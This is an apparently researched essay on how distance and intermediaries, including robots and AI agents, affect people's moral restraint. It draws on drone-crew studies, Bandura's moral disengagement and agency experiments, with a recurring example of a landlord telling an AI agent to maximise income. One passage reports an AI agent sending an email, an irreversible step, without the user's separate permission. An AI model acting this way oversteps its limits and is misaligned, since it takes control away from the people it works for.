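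Campo reports that 94% of his interviewees had some psychological response to their first kill, but he counted pride and satisfaction as responses. Of those who said the strike had changed how they thought, 93% described the change as positive, often because it had proved their competence. One of them told him, "Striking is street cred, whether you admit publicly or not". About a fifth of those with an emotional reaction felt both good and bad about the same strike, typically glad to have helped troops on the ground and sorry to have taken a life.

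Crews reported negative emotions much more often when something went wrong. Compared with a first strike, they were 3.0 times as likely to do so when friendly troops were in danger, 4.1 times as likely when the strike caused or nearly caused collateral damage, and 7.2 times as likely when it killed or nearly killed people they had not meant to hit.

Much of the distress concerns mistakes and failures to protect people, and less concerns the deaths of intended targets. Some of it comes from not killing. A British crew member told Lee that the hard occasions were when nearby civilians prevented the crew from firing and they had to leave a dangerous man free to hurt others. Another, who had watched a strike on a Taliban vehicle kill several civilians, called it "an awful nightmare". Both men cared about the people on the ground, but neither account shows that they found it hard to kill an enemy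 they believed was a legitimate target. Soldiers who kill enemies without much regret but are appalled by the death of a bystander are making the distinction that the laws of war require, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they would make it differently at close range.

Physical signs are equally ambiguous, because players of a tense game feel them too. The sensor operator in the strike that Lee observed held his breath until the missile hit, then said his heart was "beating out of my chest". The crews attributed such reactions to the stakes, because a small error could kill allies or civilians, and to commanders and intelligence staff watching the same video live.

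### Refusing to fire

Grossman's claim is about willingness to kill, whereas distress is evidence of how people feel, mostly afterwards. The ladybug experiment showed that remoteness can change how people feel about killing without clearly changing how much they kill. A few of Campo's findings concern conduct. Eight of his 111 interviewees said they were uncomfortable with killing, and four of them had avoided a strike for that reason, two openly and two without telling their superiors. Within four years, the Air Force took at least ten crew members, possibly including some of those eight, off flying duty because they were averse to killing. Lee met two people who could no longer fire at a human target, even a lawful one. One of them had been free to strike either of two men, and asked himself what right he had to decide which would live for another sixty years.

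These cases refute the strong version of Grossman's claim, that resistance to killing vanishes at the longest range. They don't show that resistance is as strong at that range as close up, because nobody counted refusals among infantry or fighter pilots who faced the same targets. Lee also interviewed a very experienced crew member who described himself as "absolutely cold" during a strike, with his heart rate barely changing.

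The people in these studies were also a selected group. Campo spoke only to crew who had killed, which excluded anyone who had refused from the start. The commander in charge of training the Air Force's drone crews told him that he warns recruits they are going to kill and lets them opt out. Earlier training also seems to matter. Former fighter and bomber pilots reported the fewest bad reactions of any group, and almost all had felt ready for their first drone strike. Former transport and reconnaissance pilots reported many more bad reactions. Both groups killed from the same distance with the same equipment, so distance cannot explain the difference.

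Sensor operators reacted worse than pilots, although Campo had expected the reverse because the pilot bears more of the responsibility. The two groups also differ in recruitment and training, so the comparison cannot settle how responsibility relates to distress.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from, or through, the armed forces. Campo was a serving officer asking aircrew about their work. Chappelle worked at the Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine, and his three co-authors worked at a private company. Their survey was anonymous, but unit commanders emailed the invitations. The Royal Air Force gave Lee access to its squadrons and printed his article in its own journal. Self-report probably distorts the results in both directions, because crews who worry about their careers may understate their symptoms, and crews who resent the comparison with video games may overstate how deeply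 the work affects them. All 111 of Campo's interviewees rejected that comparison, and several found it insulting. Campo also checked a critic's claim that crews spent more than eighty hours a week on online games, and found that the average was 2.4 hours.

Crews also have limited control over whom they kill, because other people choose the targets and authorise the strikes. According to Lee, a crew that begins preparing a strike may fire only once in every five or six attempts. The crew is the executor rather than the principal. The people who order the strike may see the same live video, a summary of it or nothing at all. Alston's warning was about the people who give the orders, so surveys of pilots cannot test it.

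Findings about Reaper crews, who are safe, far away and obliged to keep watching, may not hold for pilots of the small first-person-view drones that both sides use in enormous numbers in Ukraine. These pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's nose and steer it into a vehicle or a soldier, often from a few kilometres away and within reach of enemy fire. The picture usually cuts out on impact, so a pilot may see the victim's last seconds in close-up but not the aftermath, unless a second drone is filming.

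### When the view disappears too

Drone crews are far from the people they attack but can still see them. Someone who acts through an AI agent may be both distant from the people affected and unable to see them, as when a landlord tells an agent to maximise income. That landlord is more like someone who launches a cruise missile than a member of a Reaper drone's crew, so the distress of drone crews doesn't show that people who use AI agents will be troubled by the harm they cause.

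Seeing the target can also lead crews to hold their fire. Campo asked some of his interviewees whether they had ever held back from a strike that others wanted, and 22 of them, over a third, said they had delayed or refused to fire because something "did not feel right". All 22 believed they had prevented unintended deaths. The only evidence for this is their own word, but they could have such doubts only because they were watching a particular place and particular people. Software that recommends targets could shorten the time crews spend watching, even where a human still fires.

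Showing the principal the consequences might restore some restraint, though Campo's results on video quality suggest that a clearer picture is not enough by itself. Strong reactions were associated with a bystander's death and, in the 2019 study, with a feeling of shared responsibility for it. A landlord who gets a monthly report with photographs of the evicted tenants might feel sorry for them and still regard the evictions as the software's doing.

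## Why might distance or a go-between weaken moral restraint?

A landlord who reads about evicted tenants and blames the software for the evictions may still believe that it is wrong to make poor people homeless. Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement concerns this gap between what people believe and what they do. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) first explains what normally restrains people. They adopt moral standards as they grow up, then monitor their own conduct, compare it with those standards, and approve of themselves or condemn themselves accordingly. Much of the restraint comes before people act, because someone who expects to feel ashamed of a lie has a reason not to tell it.

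Moral restraint works only when something activates it, and people can leave it inactive without giving up their standards. The same person can therefore be scrupulous with friends and ruthless with tenants. Bandura called this process moral disengagement and described eight mechanisms that produce it.

### Eight ways to switch off self-condemnation

Three of the mechanisms change how people see the harmful act. Moral justification presents it as serving a worthy purpose, as when the landlord thinks of the extra 150 dollars a month as money for a child's education. Euphemistic labelling gives it a harmless name, such as "bringing flat 4 into line with the market". Advantageous comparison sets it beside something worse, such as a neighbour's increase of 300 dollars. Bandura thought these three together were the most powerful, because they can make people proud of the harm they do. None of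 them needs a go-between, but software can supply the harmless name and the comparison, for example by showing the landlord "revenue uplift" next to a chart of more expensive flats nearby.

Displacement of responsibility means attributing the act to an authority who ordered or approved it. Diffusion of responsibility means spreading it over many people, each of whom does a small job that seems harmless. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. "I never pulled the trigger," the guard said. "I wasn't the executioner." The landlord could likewise point to the company that built the AI agent, the firm that supplied its data and the agent itself.

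Displacement of responsibility fits the landlord less well. In Bandura's main examples, subordinates shift responsibility to the person in charge, and here the landlord is in charge. To displace responsibility, the landlord would have to treat the software as an expert whose verdict an amateur should accept. But Bandura also describes how superiors protect themselves. They hint at what they want, avoid asking questions whose answers would incriminate them, and blame overzealous subordinates if the harm becomes public. This shields them from other people's condemnation and their own. An AI agent suits such a landlord well, because the landlord can tell it to maximise income without even hinting at how.

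Distortion of consequences means ignoring, minimising or disbelieving the harm. An AI executor could trigger this mechanism more easily than any other mechanism, since a landlord who never hears from the tenants has no evidence of harm to explain away. Citing a 1970 experiment by Tilker, Bandura adds that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly when they do not see the harm they cause. If so, showing landlords what happened to their tenants would help tenants more than reminding landlords that they are responsible.

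The last two mechanisms change how the person causing harm sees the victim. Dehumanisation denies victims human qualities, and attribution of blame treats their suffering as their own fault. A landlord can think, without any software, that a struggling tenant should have found a better job. Software could encourage a mild form of dehumanisation by showing the tenant as a flat number and a probability of renewal. Bandura listed automation, along with bureaucracy and city life, among the conditions that lead people to deal with one another impersonally. But the dehumanisation he mostly had in mind was far more extreme, with propaganda portraying people as animals or demons.

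### Shocks for a "rotten bunch"

In 1975 Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested two of the mechanisms. Participants acted as supervisors who could punish a group of problem-solvers for poor work with electric shocks of varying strength, though nobody actually received the shocks. Some supervisors decided the punishment individually and others jointly. Before they began, they overheard the researchers talking over a microphone apparently left on by accident. According to Webber's *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing* (2014), some heard that the problem-solvers were perceptive and understanding, some that they were "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and some heard nothing about them.

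Supervisors punished more harshly when they decided jointly or when the researchers had insulted the problem-solvers, and most harshly when both were true. When the shocks usually failed to improve the work, supervisors sharply increased them for the people they had heard insulted. They stayed lenient towards those they had heard praised, even when punishment reliably worked.

The researchers set these conditions before anyone chose a shock, so the conditions affected how people acted, not just how they excused it afterward. Another possible explanation is that a researcher who calls people rotten may also seem to be inviting harsh treatment of them. When several people decide jointly, each has less influence on the outcome, so they may be partly right to feel less responsible. The supervisors also shared the decision with equals, whereas a landlord who instructs an AI agent shares it with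 nobody, unless the landlord thinks of the agent as a partner.

### Blurred faces

Newer experiments used AI, though it changed what people saw and did not act for them. *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions by altering the appearance* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants divided two dollars between themselves and a stranger, with one round counting for real money. In the first, 200 people saw photographs of their partners, either clear or reduced to a coarse grid of coloured squares. Those who saw blurred pictures gave about 14 cents less than those who saw clear ones. In the second, each participant saw some partners clearly and others blurred, and gave the blurred ones about 29 cents less.

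In the third experiment, participants talked to each partner over live video for 30 seconds while a filter either blurred the partner's face or left it clear. They gave the blurred partners 17 cents less. Across the three experiments, blurring increased selfishness by about 15%. This is good evidence that perceptual distance alone can change conduct, because the partner was equally far away in every case and participants knew exactly what their choice would do.

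Köbis and colleagues attribute the result to moral disengagement through depersonalisation, but they did not measure disengagement. Results from another game in the same experiments cast doubt on that explanation. Participants divided two dollars between the partner and the World Food Programme, keeping nothing for themselves. If blurring makes a partner matter less, participants should have given the charity more. They did in the second experiment, but blurring made no difference in the first, and in the live video experiment they gave the charity less when the partner's face was blurred. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation for the inconsistency. One reading is that blurring mainly makes it easier to keep money for oneself, a choice that a landlord has but an official dividing a budget between claimants does not.

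### Cause or excuse?

Most of the evidence for moral disengagement comes from questionnaires, many of them based on the one in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996). Respondents say how far they agree with statements such as "teasing someone does not really hurt them", and those who agree more tend to behave worse. *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* (Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel, 2014) combined 27 samples totalling 17,776 young people and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in aggression. The link was stronger in studies that measured both by the same method, so part of it may come from how people fill in questionnaires.

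Zhao and Yu (2021), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Disengagement and Cyberbullying*, found a correlation of 0.34 between moral disengagement and bullying done through a screen. The two reviews drew on different samples and measures, so comparing their correlations can't establish that screens make disengagement matter more. Neither correlation shows whether the same child would bully less face to face.

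A correlation between moral disengagement and harmful behavior cannot show which came first. A boy who has just hit a classmate has a reason to agree that some classmates need to be taught a lesson. If disengagement is only an excuse people make afterwards, it explains how they live with the harm but not why they did it. An AI go-between that made excuses easier would then leave their conduct unchanged.

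Studies that follow people over time could in principle show whether moral disengagement leads to aggression or follows it, but their results conflict. *The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression* (Ribeaud and Eisner, 2015) surveyed 1,032 children at about 11 and again at about 14. Within each child, excuses for aggression and aggression itself rose and fell together, but neither at 11 predicted the other at 14. *Bullying Perpetration, Moral Disengagement and Need for Popularity* (Romera, Ortega-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,017 Spanish adolescents four times, six months apart. Those who disengaged more than their classmates bullied more at the next survey, while bullying did not predict later disengagement, which seems to support Bandura. But when adolescents were compared with their own usual levels, a rise in disengagement did not predict more bullying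 six months later, whereas a rise in the wish to be popular did.

Sjögren, Thornberg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of moral disengagement as predictors of direct and indirect bullying perpetration*, tested the mechanisms separately in 471 Swedish pupils over about three months. Moral justification and displacement of responsibility slightly predicted later bullying, with standardised effects of 0.10 or less, compared with roughly 0.75 for having bullied before. Diffusion of responsibility did not predict later bullying, although the study measured it with only two questions. Distortion, or playing down the harm, predicted slightly less later bullying once the researchers controlled for the other mechanisms, but they suspect a statistical artefact because it overlapped so much with the rest. Diffusion and distortion are two of the mechanisms that an AI executor could most easily trigger,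 but the evidence for them here is weaker than for justification.

Surveys spaced this far apart are a poor test of Bandura's theory. In the theory, self-condemnation restrains people, or fails to, in the moments before a choice, so an excuse that leads to a cruel remark may leave no trace six months later. Weak effects over long periods are therefore evidence against disengagement as a lasting cause of bad character, but much weaker evidence against its influence on a landlord typing an instruction to an AI.

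Research on guilt is more helpful for judging whether moral disengagement is mainly an excuse made after misconduct. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, reviewed studies of misconduct at work. People prone to disengagement expected to feel less guilty, and this partly explained the link between disengagement and misconduct, as Bandura's theory requires. Yet after misconduct, they reported more guilt and shame. *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct* found the same in three studies, one of which measured actual cheating. This suggests that disengagement isn't mainly an excuse made afterwards, since an excuse should reduce guilt. However, these people may feel guiltier simply because they did more wrong.

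Experiments avoid the problem of timing. Webber described insects to participants in either more human or less human terms, then invited them to kill some. Participants volunteered more readily and killed more when the insects had been described in less human terms. The 1975 shock experiment and the blurred-face experiment also avoid the problem, and all three show that changing people's circumstances changes their conduct. They are weaker evidence that it does so by suppressing self-condemnation, because people may simply think that an insect described in human terms deserves more concern.

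### Cheating only as far as self-respect allows

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed the theory of self-concept maintenance in 2008 to explain why most people lie only a little even when they can't be caught. Standard economics implies that they would lie as much as it pays them to. According to the theory, people want both the money and a good opinion of themselves, so they cheat up to the point where they would have to see themselves as dishonest. On this account, anything that makes the dishonesty less obvious lets them cheat more before they reach that point.

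In one experiment, students earned money by finding pairs of numbers that added up to ten. Those whose answers the experimenter checked solved an average of 3.5 problems. Those who destroyed their answer sheets and reported their own scores claimed an average of 6.2. A third group also reported their own scores but were paid in tokens, which they exchanged for cash a few steps away, and they claimed 9.4. The tokens were worth as much as the cash, but lying for a token apparently felt less like stealing. Even that group claimed, on average, less than half of the 20 available problems.

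The general pattern of limited lying is well supported. In 2019 Johannes Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 experiments in which people could lie for money and found that they gave up about three-quarters of the possible gains. In one of Mazar's better-known experiments, students who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments appeared to cheat less, but the reminder had no detectable effect when Bruno Verschuere and colleagues coordinated a repeat in 2018, with 4,674 participants in the main analysis. That result undermines the idea that moral reminders keep people honest, but the repeat didn't test what happens when an intermediate step makes cheating easier to reinterpret.

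The theory suggests that when people delegate, the wording of the instruction affects their moral restraint. A landlord who writes "tell applicants that the damp is fixed" can hardly avoid knowing that this is a lie, while one who writes "let the flat as fast as possible" can hope that the agent will find an honest way to do it. Economists call this convenient uncertainty "moral wiggle room".

Bandura's theory makes a similar prediction, since the officials he describes also prefer hints to orders. But the person who carries out the act matters much less in self-concept maintenance. The landlord does not need to shift responsibility to anyone, because the landlord does not admit that there is anything to be responsible for.

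### An aversion to the motion itself

Some of people's reluctance to harm others may have little to do with beliefs or excuses. In 2009 Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard University, and colleagues asked people about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone drops a man from a footbridge into its path. They varied how that person would make the man fall.

| How the man falls | Share who approved |
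|---|---|
| A push with the hands | 31% |
| A push with a pole | 33% |
| A switch beside him opens a trapdoor | 59% |
| A distant switch opens a trapdoor | 63% |

Touching the man or standing next to him made almost no difference to whether people approved. Their approval depended on whether someone moved him with the force of their own muscles, which Greene called personal force. Bence Bago and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries in 2022 and found the effect of personal force in every cultural region they compared. However, the experiments measured what people approve of in a story, which is little evidence of what they would do themselves.

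In a 2012 study by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, participants carried out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face, knowing that nobody could be hurt. Their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same things, and more than when they made similar movements that didn't mimic an attack. Since there was no victim to pity, the act itself seems to have been unpleasant.

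This theory can explain why obedience fell when Milgram's teachers had to force the learner's hand onto the plate. It can't explain the larger fall when the learner moved into the same room, because the teachers still pressed the same switches. It also can't explain the result with blurred faces, because participants moved the same slider each time.

An aversion to violent motion also explains little about most uses of AI. Raising a rent requires no such motion, whether the landlord or an agent types the figure, and people were handling debts, rents and job applications by keyboard long before AI. The aversion would matter when a robot restrains a patient or a drone replaces a soldier with a knife.

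### Does distance make people think more abstractly?

In construal level theory, a broader account, Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that people think concretely about near things and abstractly about distant ones, whether the distance is in space, time, social relations or probability. People who plan to move house next year think of it as "starting a new life", but the day before the move they think about boxes and tape. Similarly, a landlord might picture the woman downstairs counting out her rent in cash, while the owner of 400 flats in another state thinks about returns.

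It is unclear whether abstract thinking makes people behave worse. Moral principles are abstract too, and Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when it was distant. Han Gong and Douglas Medin found the opposite in 2012. Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić then ran four larger experiments, published in 2014. They found that distance in time had no systematic effect. Social distance made judgments more extreme, as Eyal's team had found, but prompting people to think abstractly made judgments less extreme.

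The basic claim that distance produces abstraction has somewhat better support. A 2015 meta-analysis by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues found a medium-sized average effect, but the evidence became much weaker when Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected in 2022 for the tendency of journals to favor positive results. A large preregistered experiment in 2021 found that people thought more abstractly about the distant future, with a small effect of 0.28 standard deviations, but the later ladybug experiment found no reliable effect of this kind. Construal level theory is therefore a weak basis for expecting AI to make people less moral, even if its claim about abstraction is partly right.

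### What the theories predict about a machine

The executor and the wording of the instruction can change separately, and the theories disagree about which change should matter.

| Theory | Machine instead of a human executor | Vague goal instead of an exact order |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disengagement | More harm if the principal sees the machine as a decision-maker, or hears less about the victims | More harm, because the principal can avoid learning what will happen |
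| Self-concept maintenance | Little difference for an exact order to do wrong | Much more harm, because the principal can still feel honest |
| Aversion to the harmful motion | No difference, because either executor spares the principal the motion | No difference |
| Construal level theory | More abstract thinking if the machine seems more remote, with no clear effect on harm | More abstract thinking, with no clear effect on harm |

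Bandura's theory gives the least certain answer about AI. An AI agent may not object or report hardship as an employee might, so there is less to trigger the landlord's self-condemnation. But the landlord can also blame an employee. A landlord who sees the AI as a tool, like a letter or a calculator, has nobody else to blame, so in this respect the AI should weaken restraint less than an employee would. People who think an AI has a mind of its own should then be more willing to do harm through it than people who see it as a tool. Experiments could test this by describing the same system in both ways.

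The best way to distinguish disengagement from self-concept maintenance is to study people who must give exact orders. If they still demand more harm through a machine when they have to state the harm explicitly, vagueness cannot be the explanation, and displaced responsibility becomes more plausible. If they do so only when they can set a goal without specifying how to reach it, as in the die-roll experiments with machine delegation, either theory could explain the result. Researchers would then need to ask what people expected the machine to do, and how guilty they expected to feel, before they gave the instruction.

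Embarrassment could lead people to give different orders to machines than to other people, a difference none of these theories predicts. A landlord may hesitate to tell an employee to deceive a tenant because the employee would think badly of the landlord for asking. With an AI agent, the landlord doesn't face that embarrassment and may ask for more, even with the same conscience. An experiment can check for this by assuring people who give orders that the person carrying them out will never learn who gave them.

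## Do people feel they caused the harm when another person or a robot carries it out?

Milgram's participants divided up responsibility only afterwards, so later researchers looked for a sign of the sense of agency that people give during the act, unaware of what they are revealing. The sense of agency is the experience of being the author of an action and its effects. For example, a man who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on doesn't have to work out who turned it on.

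Psychologists distinguish this immediate feeling from the judgement people make when asked whether they caused something. A landlord might sincerely say, "I gave the instruction, so I'm responsible", and still not experience a tenant's eviction as something the landlord did. Acting through an intermediary therefore leaves tenants less protected if moral restraint depends on the immediate feeling, but may make little difference to them if it depends on the considered judgement.

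### Guessing the length of half a second

In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that people who press a key and hear a tone a moment later underestimate the time between the two. They judge it shorter when they press voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes their finger move. Haggard called this intentional binding, because intending the act seems to make it and its effect feel closer together in time.

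Suppose the tone comes 500 milliseconds after the key press. A woman might guess 440 milliseconds when she chooses to press the key and 500 when the pulse moves her finger. The 60-millisecond difference is a sign that she felt more strongly that she caused the first tone. People are poor at judging fractions of a second, so researchers average dozens of guesses of each kind and compare the averages.

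Emilie Caspar, Haggard and colleagues applied the method to obedience in 2016. Their participants could earn money by giving another volunteer a real, painful shock or a financial penalty. Sometimes participants chose for themselves, and sometimes an experimenter told them what to do. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) reports that the averages in the second 2016 experiment were 367 milliseconds when people chose freely and 426 when they followed orders. People under orders also said they felt less responsible, and their brains responded less to the tone.

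That result fits Milgram's idea that people who obey orders stop seeing the act as their own. It does not show whether the person giving the orders sees the act as theirs.

### Commanders, executors and victims

The 2018 study tested this with 36 young women in groups of three. Each woman took a turn as commander, executor (the paper says "agent") and victim. The victim sat across the table from the executor, with the commander close by. This put causal distance between the commander and the harm without hiding the victim. Each woman started with 20 euros. The researchers set the shocks at each woman's own pain threshold.

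In one condition, the executor decided 60 times whether to give a shock, earning five cents for each shock, while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and told the executor aloud what to do. Both women then estimated the time between the executor's key press and the tone that followed.

| Role in the first experiment | Average estimate of the gap | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
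| Executor, choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Executor, under orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander, only watching | 475 ms | Not reported |

According to the time estimates, giving the order produced no more sense of agency than watching somebody else decide. The commanders did not gain the sense of agency that the executors lost, a result the researchers call "socially pessimistic". Yet the commanders said they felt about as responsible as women who had chosen and pressed the key themselves. The two groups' ratings were 81.5% and 89%, a difference that could be due to chance.

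Caspar and her colleagues suspect that the commanders overstated how responsible they felt in their ratings because they knew they ought to feel responsible. But the time estimates were also an unfair test, because the commanders hadn't pressed anything themselves and were timing another woman's press.

A second experiment, with 33 new participants, dealt with part of this problem. Commanders now pressed a key that put the order on the executor's screen, and estimated the time from their key press to the tone. Their estimates still did not vary reliably with how much control they had. However, this interval included the executor's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable, so a small effect would have been harder to detect.

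The commanders' ratings varied with their control. They reported 90% responsibility when the executor had to obey, 64% when a computer scrambled their orders at random, and 42% when the executor was free to ignore them. These women seem to have reported fairly how much they had decided, since someone who only wanted to look conscientious could have claimed high responsibility throughout.

In the first experiment, participants gave slightly more shocks as commanders than as free executors (31.6 out of 60 against 29.2), but in the second they gave fewer (31.3 against 36.3). Both differences were statistically significant, so the two experiments together do not support a general rule that people do more harm when they act through somebody else.

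Commanders behaved almost identically in the two experiments, but free executors did not. The researchers think this is because the victim in the second experiment could not tell who had decided on a shock. A free executor could therefore ignore an order to spare the victim, take the five cents and let the commander look guilty. The researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, but it is plausible. If it is right, people responded to the chance to hide rather than to causal distance. The payments also make the first experiment harder to interpret. A commander's shock earned five cents each for her and the executor, while a free executor's shock earned money only for herself, so a commander could see the extra shocks as partly a favour to the executor.

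The first experiment also found that women with more psychopathic traits felt less agency as commanders than as free executors. The analysis was exploratory, and the paper is inconsistent about whether callousness or impulsiveness accounted for this difference.

### A robot presses the button

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, had participants order an executor to shock or not shock a victim. The executor was either a person working for the researchers or a mechanical device. The participant sat or lay in a separate room and watched live video of the executor's two buttons and of the victim's hand, which twitched when a shock arrived. When the participant pressed "shock" or "no shock", the matching button lit up in front of the executor, and the executor pressed it. In a third condition, the experimenter told the participant which order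 to relay to the human executor.

The researchers ran this experiment twice, once with people in a brain scanner, 38 of whom they kept in the analysis of behaviour, and once with 48 people wearing electrodes on the scalp.

| What the participant did | Shocks out of 60, scanner study | Felt responsibility | Shocks out of 60, electrode study | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded a person | 24.3 | 81% | 22.5 | 76% |
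| Commanded a robot | 24.1 | 82% | 22.6 | 86% |
| Relayed an order to a person | 24.6 (30 ordered) | 56% | 27.5 (30 ordered) | 56% |

Participants ordered the same amount of pain whether a person or a robot delivered it. They felt at least as responsible when the robot delivered it, and clearly more responsible in the electrode study. Bandura's theory predicts this for people who see the machine as a tool, since a tool cannot share the blame. Felt responsibility dropped sharply only when somebody else made the decision. Even then, ten people in each study refused to pass on at least some of the shock orders.

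The time estimates, collected only in the electrode study, did not differ between the three conditions. This comparison included 28 of the 48 participants. The researchers excluded people whose guesses bore little relation to the real gaps and people who almost never or almost always ordered shocks. No participants in either study gave shocks themselves, so the results can't show whether both kinds of executor weaken the sense of agency or neither does.

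The brain scans add little firm evidence. Scans of 23 people showed no difference between commanding a person, commanding a robot and relaying an order, but with so few people, only a large difference could have been detected. Compared with those who commanded a person, participants in an earlier study who freely pressed the shock button themselves showed stronger responses in some brain regions involved in perceiving other people. However, these were different people in a different experiment, and a measure designed specifically to detect the brain's response to another person's pain did not clearly separate the two groups.

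The electrodes, with usable data from about 30 people, did pick up a difference between the executors. A brain wave called the P3, which peaked about four-tenths of a second after the tone, differed more between shocks and non-shocks when the robot had pressed the button (8.5 microvolts against 5.1). Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders attend more to the victim's pain when they cannot shift responsibility onto another human. If so, this did not reduce the number of shocks, which was the same with either executor. The size of the P3 also did not predict how many shocks a person ordered. Later brain waves did, but they did not differ reliably between the robot and the human.

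### When the machine has something to decide

The robot and the human executor in these experiments had no choices to make, and always pressed whichever button lit up. The study therefore compares a robot and a person carrying out the same fixed instruction. A similar case is a landlord who orders a rent rise of 150 dollars for flat 4, which either an employee or a program could enter. The study doesn't test the case of a landlord who tells an AI agent to maximise income, because that agent also chooses the tenant and the amount.

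The scrambled orders in the 2018 study hint at what might happen then. When commanders could not predict what the executor would do, their felt responsibility fell by 26 percentage points, although they still chose an order and saw the shock. But unlike a random scrambler, an AI agent pursues someone's goals, so a landlord who wanted more income and got it may feel more responsible for the result than a commander whose order was scrambled at random.

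Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied a situation closer to this case in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In their second experiment, with 47 people in the main analysis, participants played a simple game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. In one condition, they pressed an arrow key, the computer said the matching "left" or "right", and the ghost moved that way. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

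Participants judged the gap between their key press and the computer's voice to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than expected, a sign that they felt agency over the computer's first response. They showed no such sign for the ghost's movement, whichever key they had pressed. In an earlier experiment with pairs of people, *Action and perception in social contexts*, leaders likewise felt agency over the follower's action but not over that action's effect.

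Didion and colleagues asked participants directly whether they had caused the ghost to move. Most of those who had chosen the direction said yes, while most of those who had pressed the space bar said no, whether they won or lost the points. This is the best available evidence that a vague instruction, such as pressing the space bar, weakens people's belief that they caused the outcome, and that acting through a computer does not weaken it by itself. But nobody was hurt, the stakes were a few points in a game, and participants who pressed the space bar could only hope for luck from the machine.

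In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students had a real general-purpose AI agent carry out tasks such as handling email and checking a submission. They mostly rated its work as successful, yet some regretted that it had acted without asking, a reaction the paper calls "delegation regret". One student admitted having told the agent to send an email, but still felt it should have paused to get separate permission before the irreversible step of sending it.

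Programmers interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were still responsible for checking code they hadn't written or followed closely. One worried that letting "something else act on our behalf" could be bad for people's responsibility for their actions. How much responsibility they took on depended partly on the stakes, and some deliberately stopped thinking about routine work. None of this concerns harm to a third person, and regret about an unauthorised email is quite different from guilt about an eviction.

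Experiments with harmful decisions have mostly used AI as an adviser. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets playing drone operators reported less responsibility when an AI advised them, though their time estimates indicated more agency in the morally difficult cases. The commanders in the 2018 study showed the opposite pattern, reporting high responsibility while their time estimates indicated little agency.

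None of these experiments combines a machine that makes choices, a real victim and a measure of agency. A researcher could combine all three by replacing the robot in the 2022 design with an AI agent, telling it to earn the participant as much money as possible, and letting it discover that giving shocks earns more.

### Does the time estimate measure agency?

When a person's ratings and time estimates disagree, critics of intentional binding give reasons not to treat the estimates as the truth and dismiss the ratings as politeness. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) collects several. Marc Buehner showed in 2012 that people also judge the gap between two events to be shorter when a machine causes the second event, with no intention involved. Other researchers have found that voluntary movements don't always produce more binding than passive ones. In a 2019 study by Schwarz and colleagues, giving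 people a choice of action raised their ratings of agency but didn't change their time estimates.

On this evidence, binding may partly reflect the belief that one event caused another. That belief cannot fully explain the results of the 2016 experiment, because the key caused the tone whether participants chose freely or followed an experimenter's order. Choosing freely must have changed something else, which could equally have been their attention to the tone or their feeling of authorship.

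Binding also measures the wrong part of what a principal does. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* separates agency over a decision, a bodily action and an outcome, and argues that research has concentrated on bodily actions. The time estimates used to measure binding concern the link between the action and its outcome. A principal makes the decision and leaves the action to someone else, so we should expect weak binding even in a commander who feels entirely responsible for choosing the shock.

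The measure may be even less reliable when the partner is a machine. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people moved together, but not when a person moved with a computer. If that result holds more widely, equal time estimates for human and robot executors are not good evidence that people experience the two the same way.

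Neither measure clearly predicts conduct better than the other. In the 2022 electrode study, commanders who ordered fewer shocks reported more responsibility (a correlation of −0.39 between shocks and responsibility) and gave shorter time estimates, which indicate more agency (a correlation of 0.44 between shocks and estimated time). Both correlations are moderate. Feeling less responsible may lead commanders to order more shocks, but commanders who have ordered many shocks also have a reason to play down their responsibility.

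### Can training preserve the sense of agency?

Armies train some people mainly to obey and others to answer for their own and their subordinates' actions, so soldiers are a natural group in which to study the effect of training. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) gave the shock task to Belgian soldiers, who pressed the key themselves, either freely or on an experimenter's orders.

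The first study compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students. As usual, the students had a weaker sense of agency under orders. The cadets' sense of agency did not drop under orders, because it was already weak when they were free to choose. It made no difference whether the person giving the orders was an army captain in uniform or a scientist in ordinary clothes.

In the second study, 27 privates and 28 junior cadets also showed no difference in sense of agency between choosing freely and following orders. But 30 senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years, had results similar to those of the civilians in the first study. Their time estimates indicated more agency than the privates' when they chose freely, but their sense of agency fell when they followed orders. So if officer training preserves the sense of agency, it does so for free choices and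 doesn't stop orders from reducing it.

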